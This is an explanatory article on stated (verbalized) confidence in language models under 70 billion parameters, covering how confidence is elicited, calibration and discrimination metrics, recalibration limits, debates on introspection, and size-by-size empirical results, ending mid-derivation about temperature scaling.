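# Stated Confidence in Language Models under 70 Billion Parameters

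## What stated confidence is and why small models are doubted

A language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next and picks one. To judge how far to trust a model's answer, a person can ask the model how confident it is. The number or phrase it writes in response is its stated confidence, which most research papers call verbalized confidence. If the number is accurate, answers given with "90%" confidence should be correct about nine times in ten. Researchers dispute how often that holds for language models of any size, and the doubts are strongest for small models, which here means models with fewer than 70 billion parameters.

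### Asking for a number

One sentence in a prompt is enough to ask a model for its confidence. A typical prompt is "Answer the question, then give the probability from 0 to 100 that your answer is correct. What is 952 − 55?", and a typical reply is "897, 61". The subtraction problem and the 61% come from an illustration in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022). The answer is right, but one case can't show whether 61 was a good estimate. Testing that requires collecting many answers given with a confidence of 61 and checking whether about 61% of them are correct.

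Researchers ask for confidence in different ways. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) compared a one-stage prompt like the one above with a two-stage prompt, which gets the answer first and then asks for the probability. They also had models choose from a list of phrases running from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance", and turned each phrase into a probability using a survey of 123 people. Numbers are more common than phrases. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) collected 53 papers on the subject and found that 61% used numerical scales and 78% obtained the confidence by prompting alone.

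Very small models can fail to state their confidence in the requested format. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked eleven models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters for an answer letter, a comma and a whole number. Ten followed the format more than 96% of the time. Llama 3.2 1B did so in only 27.7% of replies, though a less strict parser recovered a usable number from 71.6%.

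Stated confidence has two main rivals. One is token probability, which an outside program reads directly from the model's computation. For an answer made of tokens t₁ to tₙ, the model's probability for the whole answer to a question q is the product

P(answer | q) = p(t₁ | q) × p(t₂ | q, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | q, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so longer answers tend to score lower, and researchers often adjust for length. It is harder to correct for the fact that this product is the probability of one wording, not of the claim the user cares about. Asked who the first US president was, a model splits its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", although they are the same answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided this problem by showing the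 model its own proposed answer, asking whether it was true or false, and measuring the probability of the option "True". This measure, which they call P(True), is still a token probability, since the model never writes a number.

The other alternative to stated confidence is self-consistency. Someone asks the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks its tokens, and counts how often the same answer comes back. If seven replies out of ten are 897, the score is 0.7. This method needs many replies and a rule for deciding when two differently worded answers agree. Tian and colleagues used another language model to decide. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the wider field, estimates that such methods take 2 to 20 times as much computation as an ordinary answer, or more.

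People use stated confidence because it needs only text access and one reply. Shen has in mind organisations that run small models on confidential data, on offline devices, or on budgets that rule out paying for each query. They need to decide when the model should answer and when it should hand the question to a person, and a number beside each answer is the simplest basis for that decision.

The access argument is weaker for small models than for commercial ones, though. Many small models are open-weight, meaning the developer has published the parameters, so anyone who runs one on their own machine can in principle read its token probabilities. Shen replies that the finished text interfaces through which people actually use these models rarely expose those probabilities.

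### What counts as small

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and their count mostly decides what hardware the model needs. If the software stores each parameter in 8 bits, or one byte, a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 70 gigabytes of memory, as *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2025) points out. By the same arithmetic it takes 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and 35 at 4 bits. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a rough guide to the machines involved, in terms of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the work:

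| Parameters | Hardware that can run the model |
|---|---|
| 1–7 billion | A laptop or gaming computer with 8–16 GB of graphics memory; phones begin to cope at 1–3 billion |
| 7–13 billion | A high-end consumer GPU with 16–24 GB |
| 13–70 billion | One server with a single high-end GPU of 40–80 GB |
| Above 70 billion | Several high-end GPUs or a specialised cluster, as in a data centre |

These boundaries are approximate. Shen ran all eleven models, up to 14 billion parameters, on one MacBook Air with 32 gigabytes of memory, using versions that store each parameter in fewer bits. A model that fits in memory can still be too slow to use comfortably. *Bridging the Digital Divide* found that very few pairings of a consumer device with a model above 4 billion parameters produced more than ten tokens a second.

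A 70-billion-parameter model is near the limit of what one high-end GPU can hold, which is about the only physical justification for the cutoff. Published definitions of "small" are much lower. *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026) reports upper bounds of roughly 5 to 10 billion parameters in the literature and no universal threshold. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough for one user, which in 2025 covered most models below 10 billion. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) reserves "tiny" for models under 3 billion. The 70-billion cutoff is a convention, and it groups a half-billion-parameter model that runs on a phone with a 65-billion-parameter model that runs on a server.

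A parameter count is also a poor guide to ability unless the model's release date is known. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) describes a steady rise in ability per parameter as developers improve data, algorithms and architectures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the doubling time on reasoning benchmarks at about three and a half months. Benchmarks are an imperfect measure, but at that rate ability per parameter would grow nearly elevenfold in a year, and a new 7-billion-parameter model would match a year-old model with about 75 billion parameters.

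*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found no similar improvement in factual recall. Across 100 open-weight models, larger ones recalled more facts, but newer ones did no better than older ones of the same size. At a given size, accuracy rose by 0.0013 a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, whereas the reasoning trend predicted 0.0129. Size is therefore a decent guide to how much a model has memorised but a bad guide to how well it reasons. Anyone who doubts small models because of weak reasoning needs to specify which generation they mean.

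Mixture-of-experts models are even harder to classify as small or large. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The memory it needs depends on its total number of parameters, while the computation per token depends on the number active for that token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters in total but uses about 22 billion for any one token, so it is small only by its active parameter count.

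Models of equal size can also differ in their training. Training starts with predicting text, and a model with only this training, called a base model, continues whatever text it receives. An instruction-tuned model has had further training in following requests, which makes it sensible to ask how confident it is. Many developers add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of reply that people prefer. A reasoning model has been trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers, so its stated confidence comes after text in which it may have checked its answer or only appeared to.

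### Early work, 2022 to 2023

Three papers shaped this subject, and later work still relies on them, although newer models have replaced the ones they tested. Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied models of 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters, all below the 70-billion limit, and found that P(True) became more informative in almost all cases as size grew. They also tried having a model write its confidence in steps of ten from 0% to 100%. Early experiments showed no major gains, and they did not pursue the idea further, but they suggested that someone return to it.

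Lin and colleagues were the first to train a model to state its confidence, using GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. Their training set held about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, each with GPT-3's answer and a label showing how often GPT-3 got that type of question right. They chose arithmetic partly because GPT-3's abilities there differ so much from people's that copying human expressions of doubt would not work. The result carried over unevenly to new kinds of question. On questions with several correct answers, the mean squared error of the stated probabilities was 0.220, against 0.341 for writing the same number every time. On multiplication and division it was 0.155, no better than the 0.153 for the constant. They also tried smaller models, including a 7-billion-parameter GPT-3, but its arithmetic was so poor that writing 0% beside every answer would have been reasonably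 calibrated, so the demonstration left small models out.

Tian and colleagues showed that language models do not always need special training to state their confidence well. They prompted ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-70B-chat on trivia, science questions and questions built around common misconceptions. For the closed models, stated confidence usually matched accuracy better than probabilities estimated from ten repeated samples, often halving the calibration error. Llama-2-70B-chat gained less consistently. On trivia, its calibration error was 0.071 with stated confidence and 0.151 with sampled probabilities, but stated confidence was worse at picking out which answers to keep (0.793 against 0.865 on a score where higher is better). Llama-2-70B-chat was the smallest model in the comparison whose size was public, which raised the question of how well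 far smaller models would do.

### The sceptic's argument

The confidence that small models state offers little reassurance, because it is high even in models that are often wrong. Shen found a median stated confidence between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both of his question sets, including models that answered barely a quarter of the questions correctly. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

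1. A stated confidence is meaningful only if it reports an assessment of the model's own answer.
2. Making that assessment takes reasoning ability that small models lack.
3. Text teaches a model how confident people sound, and this is enough to produce a fluent number.

The conclusion is that small models' numbers are imitation.

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) state the claim about imitation clearly in a position paper, *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*. They argue that a model's answer to "how sure are you?" is more generated text, and that the model has "learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right". On their account, any calibration has to come from outside the model, for instance from a correction that someone fits to questions with known answers. All three have ties to a company, Duo Dimensio, and they argue for a rival class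 of models that learn from numerical records, so the paper is advocacy as well as analysis.

Other researchers have looked for evidence that models imitate the expressions of confidence in their training text. Ulmer and colleagues counted expressions of certainty in different kinds of text and found that their frequency varied widely. "100" is very common in newspaper articles, where people are quoted saying they are completely sure, while "50" is much more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. They then gave exam questions to six commercial models and compared how often each phrase appeared in the text collections and in the replies. The rankings agreed moderately, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.53 (1 would be identical order), and more weakly for numbers, at 0.06 to 0.47. They could not confirm that the models had trained on those texts, and a model could favor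 the same phrases as the texts and still use them appropriately. Yang and colleagues go further in their survey, citing earlier work as good evidence that any link between accuracy and confidence expressed in words comes from accidental features of the training data.

None of this is specific to small models. Vandeventer and colleagues state that greater scale does not fix the problem, and Ulmer and colleagues tested commercial models. Trusting a large model's stated confidence but not a small one's therefore depends on the claim that assessing an answer takes more reasoning ability than small models have. It is generally accepted that small models reason less well on complex tasks, and *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* lists this among their known limits. But this does not establish that judging a short answer, such as one to a trivia question, requires the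 kind of reasoning they do poorly.

The sceptic also requires the number to reflect the model's assessment of its own answer, and numbers could match the record of right and wrong answers without doing so. Lin and colleagues pointed out that a model could be well calibrated by imitating a well-calibrated person, without holding that person's beliefs. In a footnote about their own experiments, Kadavath and colleagues raised the related worry that a model that seems to predict whether it knows an answer might have learned only how hard the question is in general.

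## What would make a stated confidence meaningful

If a model's stated confidences match how often its answers are right, they help a person decide which answers to double-check, even if the model never assessed those answers. Different experiments are needed to determine whether it did.

### Calibration and discrimination

Write C for the stated confidence, as a number between 0 and 1. A model is calibrated if

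P(answer is correct | C = c) = c

for every value c that it writes. Real models miss this by some amount, and the usual summary of the miss is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving bigger bins more weight:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

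Here n is the number of answers, nₘ is the number in bin m, and a score of zero is perfect. Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024), in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, used 20 bins and warned that the result is sensitive to the number of bins and how they are defined. They also noted that a model could score perfectly by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which would not help anyone choose between answers.

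The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence cᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower score is better. A model can score badly because its stated confidence is too high or too low, or because it states the same confidence for right and wrong answers, and the score alone doesn't show which.

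Discrimination is how well the numbers separate right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is simpler than its name. Take every possible pair of one right answer and one wrong answer. A pair scores 1 if the right answer has the higher confidence, ½ if the two tie, and 0 otherwise. AUROC is the average score:

AUROC = (1 / RW) Σᵢ Σⱼ s(cᵢ, cⱼ)

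where i runs over the R right answers, j over the W wrong ones, and s is the score of the pair. Random numbers give 0.5 on average and perfect separation gives 1. This is the version in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026). Some papers leave out the rule for ties, and under their formula a model that always writes the same number would get 0 instead of 0.5. The rule matters for small models, because a model that writes 95% beside nearly all its right answers and nearly all its wrong ones produces mostly ties.

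Psychologists measure the same two things in people. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, call discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity", where metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5's confidence on multiple-choice questions exceeded its accuracy but still separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.778.

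### Three models with the same accuracy

Suppose three models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. Model A states 60% confidence in every answer. Model B states 95% for its right answers and 85% for its wrong ones. Model C gets 45 of 50 easy questions right and 15 of 50 hard ones, and it states 90% for every easy question and 30% for every hard one.

| Model | What it writes | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
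|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% always | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| B | 95% if right, 85% if wrong | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1 |
| C | 90% if easy, 30% if hard | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but it gives both answers the same confidence in all 2,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Model B ranks every right answer above every wrong one but is badly calibrated. Its 60 answers at 95% confidence are all right, a gap of 0.05 between confidence and accuracy, and its 40 answers at 85% are all wrong, a gap of 0.85. Its ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With a single bin from 80% to 100%, average confidence would be 91% and accuracy 60%, so the same replies would have an ECE of 0.31.

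Model C looks best overall. In 1,575 of the 2,400 pairs, a right answer to an easy question gets a higher number than a wrong answer to a hard one. Another 750 pairs tie because both questions are easy or both are hard. In the last 75 pairs, the wrong answer is to the easy question and gets the higher number. Counting each tie as half, Model C scores (1,575 + 375) / 2,400, or about 0.81.

Model C's confidence depends only on whether a question is easy. Every answer to an easy question gets 90%, so among those questions every correct answer ties with every incorrect one and AUROC is 0.5. The same is true among the hard questions. A good AUROC on a mixed set of questions is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence comes from assessing its answers.

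### What recalibration can repair

Model B's numbers are easy to fix. Someone with a set of answers marked right or wrong can see that model B states 95% when it is right and 85% when it is wrong, and can replace those numbers with 100% and 0%. ECE and Brier score then both fall to zero. This can't be done for model A because it always states 60%, so any formula would convert all its numbers to the same value.

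The argument holds for any recalibration g that is strictly increasing, meaning that a higher number always stays higher. For any two stated confidences a and b,

g(a) > g(b) exactly when a > b.

Applying g doesn't change AUROC, because AUROC depends only on which number in a pair is higher. But g can correct calibration, which depends on the values themselves, by changing those values as needed.

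Some recalibration methods never reverse the order of two confidences but can make them equal. Isotonic regression, for example, fits a step function to the data and can map several different confidences to the same value. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that this creates ties. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) states as a proposition that such a map cannot improve AUROC, which is slightly too strong when ties count as half. If a wrong answer had 90% confidence and a right one 10%, mapping both to 50% would raise AUROC from 0 to 0.5. That gain comes from removing a misleading distinction, and the map still cannot place a right answer above a wrong one unless it was already above it.

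Measurements in two papers support this argument. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Platt scaling, which passes the stated probability through an S-shaped curve with two fitted parameters, lowered calibration error for the models tested but changed AUROC by at most 0.003. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes an outside program that estimates a model's confidence, and tests it on subject areas missing from the program's training data. About 100 marked answers were enough to reduce ECE from 0.271 to 0.050, but they did not restore the discrimination the program had lost on those subjects.

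Dey and colleagues express the limit as a sum. When a recalibration replaces each confidence with a new value, the Brier score of the result is

Brier = outcome noise + information missing from the number + mapping error.

Outcome noise is the part of the error that nobody could predict, even with full details of the question and answer. Mapping error is the average squared gap between the recalibrated confidence and the true accuracy of answers given the original confidence, and it is the only term that recalibration can reduce. In one example, a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, but every mistake comes from confusing minutes with hours. The model is perfectly calibrated, but a reader who checked the units could predict every mistake. If the model had stated 0.9 every time, recalibrating to 0.8 would have lowered the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16,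 the lowest that recalibration could achieve.

A correction that uses extra information can do more. Someone with a label for each question's difficulty could turn model A's constant 60% into model C's 90% and 30%, but the improvement would come entirely from the labels.

This weakens one part of the sceptic's argument. Vandeventer and colleagues are right that people can calibrate a language model from outside, for instance with temperature scaling, a correction with one fitted parameter. Good calibration after a correction is therefore weak evidence about the model, and a badly calibrated number can still be informative, as with model B. Discrimination is better evidence because it must be present in the numbers before any correction.

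### Four possible sources of the number

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) uses the example question "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?" A model answers "architect", which is wrong. Suppose it also states 85% confidence. That number could come from at least four sources.

A model's stated confidence could be a fixed habit. People treat multiples of five as round numbers, as Ulmer and colleagues describe, and use them to signal that they don't know the exact value. A model trained on people's text could learn to use these numbers without learning why people use them, and write 85% beside almost any answer.

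The number could also reflect how hard the question is. Henry Feilden is less famous than Albert Einstein, and questions about obscure people are harder. A model can learn this from text and lower its number for unfamiliar names regardless of its answer, as model C does.

A model that does take the answer into account might judge only whether it is plausible. If the question asks for a person's occupation, for example, the model can rule out "board game" but not "architect", because only the latter is an occupation. Anyone who reads the question and the answer can make that judgement, so a model has no advantage when it judges its own answer rather than someone else's.

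Finally, the number could depend on the model's own state. For example, the model may have given "architect" only a slightly higher probability than "priest", or nothing in the model may link Feilden to any occupation. A number that reflected such facts would contain self-knowledge, meaning information about the model's reliability that an outside observer could not get from the question and answer alone.

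Difficulty and self-knowledge can be hard to separate. A model that has learned that it, in particular, is bad at multiplication knows something about itself that an observer couldn't know without testing it, even if its stated confidence depends only on the type of question. Difficulty counts as a surface pattern only when any reader can see it in the question. The four sources can also combine, so an experiment may find that a stated confidence depends on several of them.

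The common measures don't distinguish between these sources. Yang, Tsai and Yamada's "meaningfulness" measure tests whether a model's stated confidences are distributed differently on different datasets. If they look the same on easy and hard datasets, they mean little. The measure detects a habit of giving the same confidences regardless of difficulty, but model C would pass it easily.

### Tests that separate the sources

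Five experiments can help, and each source predicts its own pattern of results.

| Test | Fixed habit | Difficulty of the question | Plausibility to any reader | Model's own state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare answers to equally hard questions | AUROC 0.5 | AUROC 0.5 | Above 0.5 if wrong answers look less plausible | Can stay above 0.5 even if right and wrong answers look equally plausible |
| Swap the answer and ask for confidence again | No change | No change | Follows how plausible the new answer looks | Can differ between two answers that look equally plausible |
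| Reword the question, keeping its meaning | No change, or a change tied to the wording | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Let another model predict the confidence | Succeeds once it knows the habit | Succeeds from the question alone | Succeeds from question and answer | Falls short, while the original number predicts errors better |
| Alter the internal state, keeping the text the same | No change | No change unless the alteration affects how the model represents the question | No change unless it affects how the model represents the text of the question or answer | Changes with the state that carries the assessment |

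Holding difficulty fixed requires a way to measure it, such as the share of other models that answer the question correctly. The test then removes model C's advantage, but any remaining link between stated confidence and correctness could still reflect how plausible the answer sounds.

Swapping the answer addresses that, if the experimenters choose the new answers well. *Wired for Overconfidence* replaced "architect" with several other answers, including the correct one, "politician", and two wrong ones, "priest" and "board game". Lower stated confidence in "board game" would show only that the model responds to the answer. Comparing "politician" with "priest" is more informative because both are ordinary occupations. In the study's test of a 3-billion-parameter model, stated confidence depended on the answer but hardly on whether it was correct.

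Rewording is the weakest of the five tests. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) uses a careful version that keeps the answer fixed and varies only the wording of the request for confidence. If the number changes a lot, it probably depends on the wording. A steady number is harder to interpret, because three of the four sources would produce one, and so would a habit of always giving the same number.

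The comparison with another model tests for what philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates this with hunger, which a person can recognise without watching their own behaviour but others have to infer from signs. The analogous test for a model is whether its stated confidence predicts its errors better than an outsider could from the text. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) cites an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour.

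Such a result has another possible explanation. According to *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), the outsider may do worse only because the two models differ in their training data or in what they learn easily. With small models, the comparison can also mislead in the opposite direction. A much larger outsider may spot a small model's mistakes better than the small model does because it knows the right answer, even if the small model has useful information about itself.

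An experimenter can change a model's activations, the numbers it computes to produce each token, while keeping the text the same. If the stated confidence changes, those activations help cause it. But they may represent something other than the model's confidence, such as the difficulty of the question, because everything a language model does depends on its activations. The experimenter also has to show that the altered activations represent an assessment of the answer, and that changing other activations by a similar amount does not have a similar effect.

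### Whether a model's number can be a report

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, examine whether language models have credences, the philosophical term for degrees of confidence in a claim. They argue that researchers who attribute confidence to a model generally mean it literally. Researchers say they want models to be honest about their own uncertainty, whereas someone who only wanted useful probabilities wouldn't care whether they reflected the model's beliefs.

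It is less clear whether the credences exist. Keeling and Street find it plausible but unproven. The best evidence they discuss comes from probes, which are simple classifiers that can use a model's activations to predict, better than chance, whether a statement is true. This shows that the activations contain information about truth, but not that the model holds a belief or that the belief comes in degrees. Keeling and Street note that a desire whose strength happened to track the truth would give the same result.

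Keeling and Street are more sceptical about stated confidence as evidence. One reason is that a model could write "75%" by imitation, without having any credence to report. They also object that a model draws its number at random from several candidates, so the number it writes cannot directly reveal a credence. This objection is weaker than the first. A bathroom scale that wobbles still measures weight, and repeated readings make it more accurate. Keeling and Street accept that collecting many replies at neutral sampling settings would avoid the distortion, but they find no known mechanism connecting the credence to the replies. Experiments on a model's internals could identify one.

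Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use a weaker standard that doesn't require beliefs. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. It claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done, and they attributed the description to mimicry. They then asked Gemini to write a sentence and judge from it whether its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens, was high or low. When Gemini judged correctly, they counted it as introspection because the temperature had affected the sentence, which in turn had led to the judgement.

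They say a model could treat its uncertainty the same way, by measuring its self-consistency and reporting the result. That would count as introspection too, provided the model did the sampling and reporting itself.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this is too generous. Suppose someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly say whether they have a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but nobody would call this introspection. Song and colleagues therefore add the condition that a model's way of learning about itself must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. A model that reports agreement among its own samples would presumably fail, since anyone with access to it could draw the same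 samples and count. The model doesn't have to be more reliable than a much larger model reading the same text, because the larger model does far more computation.

A repeat of the temperature experiment tested four commercial models, two from OpenAI and two from Google, with varied instructions. The models nearly always said their temperature was high when asked for a "crazy" sentence, and said it was low when asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, models judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models that saw the same prompt and sentence. Models have no obvious reason to keep track of temperature, so these results leave open whether they have better access to their uncertainty about an answer.

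Research on people has a similar dispute. Steyvers and Peters write that human confidence is usually thought to rest on a second-order representation, a separate evaluation of the mental state that produced the answer. Language models may not form one unless their design includes it or a prompt asks for it. But Steyvers and Peters also describe a theory that people's confidence comes from how consistently candidate answers come to mind, much as in self-consistency.

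Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, require both privileged access and a second-order representation for introspection. They argue that privileged access isn't enough because one state can vary with another without representing it. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passed a threshold. Its reports would be reliable and would draw on access that outsiders lack, but the program would not be monitoring itself in any interesting sense. To rule out such a mechanism, researchers need evidence of how the model is organised inside as well as a record of accurate reports.

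Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong notion of introspection and that others exist. One view is that people learn about their own minds by the same kind of inference they use on other people. Another is that a person answers "do I believe this?" by considering whether it is true. If either view is right about people, a model that rereads its answer and judges its plausibility is doing something close to ordinary human self-assessment, although another reader could do it equally well. It is therefore unclear whether the sceptic's demand that a number express the model's assessment of its own answer requires inside information or only an ordinary reading of the answer.

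### Informative to a user or understood by the model

Users can mostly ignore this dispute. They need good calibration and discrimination on the kind of questions they ask, and model C could serve them well. A user who kept the 50 answers it gave at 90% confidence and handed the other 50 questions to a person would have 45 right answers among the 50 kept. But if all the user's questions were hard, its stated confidence would be useless for choosing between answers. The test that holds difficulty fixed therefore matters to users as well as philosophers, and so does rewording, because different people ask the same thing in different ways.

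The other three tests bear mainly on what the model itself contributes. Swapping the answer shows whether the number depends on the answer. Comparing the model with another shows whether the number contains any information that the text doesn't. Altering the internal state shows which computation produces the number. A user may not mind if a second model could have predicted the number, because getting it from the first model still takes less compute than running a second. But the result matters a great deal for the claim that the first model understands how reliable it is. Even a model that did well on all three tests would not meet the standard of Singh and colleagues without evidence of a separate process that represents the model's own states.

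A number or phrase could also be meaningful without matching human usage. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, point out that a model might write "perhaps" when it is quite sure. If it did so consistently, a user could learn what the word meant for that model. Liu and Cohan estimated how sure a model was of each sentence from how rarely other replies to the same question contradicted it, and averaged these estimates for each phrase, across 13 models and 11 datasets.

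The codes carried over only partly from one dataset to another. For the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, a phrase's average confidence on one set of questions missed the model's actual confidence in new sentences by 0.14 on the same dataset and 0.26 on a different one. For the 32-billion version, the errors were 0.11 and 0.13. The larger model's phrases kept a steadier meaning, but partly because hedged sentences differed from unhedged ones. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a hedge, the correlation between the larger model's rankings of phrases on different datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27. The confidence attached to a phrase also tended to rise and fall with the model's accuracy on the dataset, which would happen if the phrases partly tracked how hard the questions were.

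## How accurate stated confidence is at different model sizes

In most comparisons, larger language models have lower calibration error. This difference is hard to interpret because larger models also answer more questions correctly. A model that stated 90% confidence in every answer would become better calibrated as its accuracy rose toward 90%.

### An early comparison

In December 2024, Yang, Tsai and Yamada published a comparison of eleven models on ten sets of questions, using 17 prompts. Eight were open-weight: Google's Gemma 1.1 with 2 and 7 billion parameters, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion, and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 with 7, 32, 72 and 110 billion. The other three were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, whose sizes OpenAI has not published. Newer models have replaced all eleven, so the exact figures are mostly of historical interest.

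Models with at least 70 billion parameters had an ECE of about 0.1. The much smaller Gemma 1.1 2B was right about equally often whatever confidence it stated. When a prompt contained examples, it often copied a confidence value from them. The researchers discarded those replies and left the model out of their comparison of prompts.

Models of every size were overconfident. Larger models were better calibrated mostly because they were more accurate, though in some families the largest models also stated somewhat lower confidence. Stated confidence also stayed high across question sets, while average accuracy ranged from about 50% on the hardest set to 90% on the easiest.

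The best prompt depended on model size. For Gemma 1.1 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 1.5 7B, it helped most to ask for the probability that the answer was correct instead of a "confidence score". Adding worked examples or asking for four ranked guesses made their numbers less reliable. The larger models gained most from a long prompt that combined the probability wording with five examples and an explanation of what the number should reflect, which reduced their average gap to seven points. But this "large" group included Qwen 1.5 32B, which is under the 70-billion cutoff. The results therefore show a difference between models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and models of 32 billion or more, but don't support a dividing line at 70 billion.

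### Eleven models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters

Shen studied the smaller sizes more closely, using newer models from three families: Qwen2.5 at five sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and 3.2 at three sizes from 1 to 8 billion, and Gemma 3 at 1, 4 and 12 billion. Each model answered 1,271 grade-school science questions from ARC-Challenge and 617 questions from TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. Shen used another 200 questions from each set to fit corrections.

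Shen had to shuffle the answer options in the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA before using it. The correct option always came first, so a model that always answered "A" would have had a perfect score. After the shuffle, always answering "A" scored 24.8%, close to chance.

The table averages Shen's results over both question sets and over models of similar size.

| Parameters | Models | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
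|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1.5 billion | 4 | 33% | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 3–4 billion | 3 | 59% | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| 7–8 billion | 2 | 71% | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 12–14 billion | 2 | 82% | 0.12 | 0.61 |

Calibration improves a great deal with size, even though median stated confidence stays between 0.80 and 1.00 throughout. If a model gives nearly every answer the same confidence c, and c is higher than its accuracy, then

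ECE ≈ c − accuracy.

Each extra point of accuracy then lowers the ECE by a point, even if the model's stated confidence stays the same. Shen's figures fit this closely, with a correlation of −0.98 between accuracy and ECE across the 22 combinations of model and question set. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, accuracy on TruthfulQA rises by 56 points and ECE falls by 50.

In the models below 2 billion parameters, AUROC ranges from 0.48 to 0.53, close to chance. The highest value is 0.655, for Qwen2.5 14B on ARC-Challenge. AUROC doesn't automatically rise with accuracy. Gemma 3 12B answered 89.2% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly, but its AUROC was 0.509, so its confidence was almost useless for identifying the 10.8% it got wrong. On TruthfulQA, its AUROC was 0.640.

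Shen also tested a reworded prompt on TruthfulQA with three models of 1, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Accuracy changed by at most four points, and median confidence stayed between 0.90 and 0.95. With the new prompt, all three AUROCs were between 0.54 and 0.58. The two smaller models improved, while Qwen2.5 14B dropped from 0.629.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, each with ten answers, and a confidence score that depended only on the question's difficulty, like that of model C in the previous section. The score's AUROC was 0.83. None of Shen's models came near this value, though the comparison is loose because real question sets have a different mix of difficulty.

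### Why temperature scaling fails on weak models

Shen tried to correct the numbers with temperature scaling, which adjusts every confidence c with a single fitted parameter T:

ĉ = σ(logit(c) / T)

Here logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)), and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the result back into a number between 0 and 1. This T is separate from the temperature that controls how randomly a model picks tokens. A larger T moves confidence closer to 50%. If c is 90%, T = 2 gives 75%, T = 10 gives 55% and T = 100 gives 50.5%.

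No value of T takes 90% below 50%. For any confidence above one half, the logit is positive, and dividing it by a positive T leaves it positive, so ĉ also stays above one half. This is a problem for a model that is usually wrong. If all its stated confidences are above one half, the average corrected confidence is too. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy, because overconfidence in one bin and underconfidence in another cancel in the overall averages but not in the ECE. Therefore

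ECE ≥ average ĉ − accuracy > ½ − accuracy.

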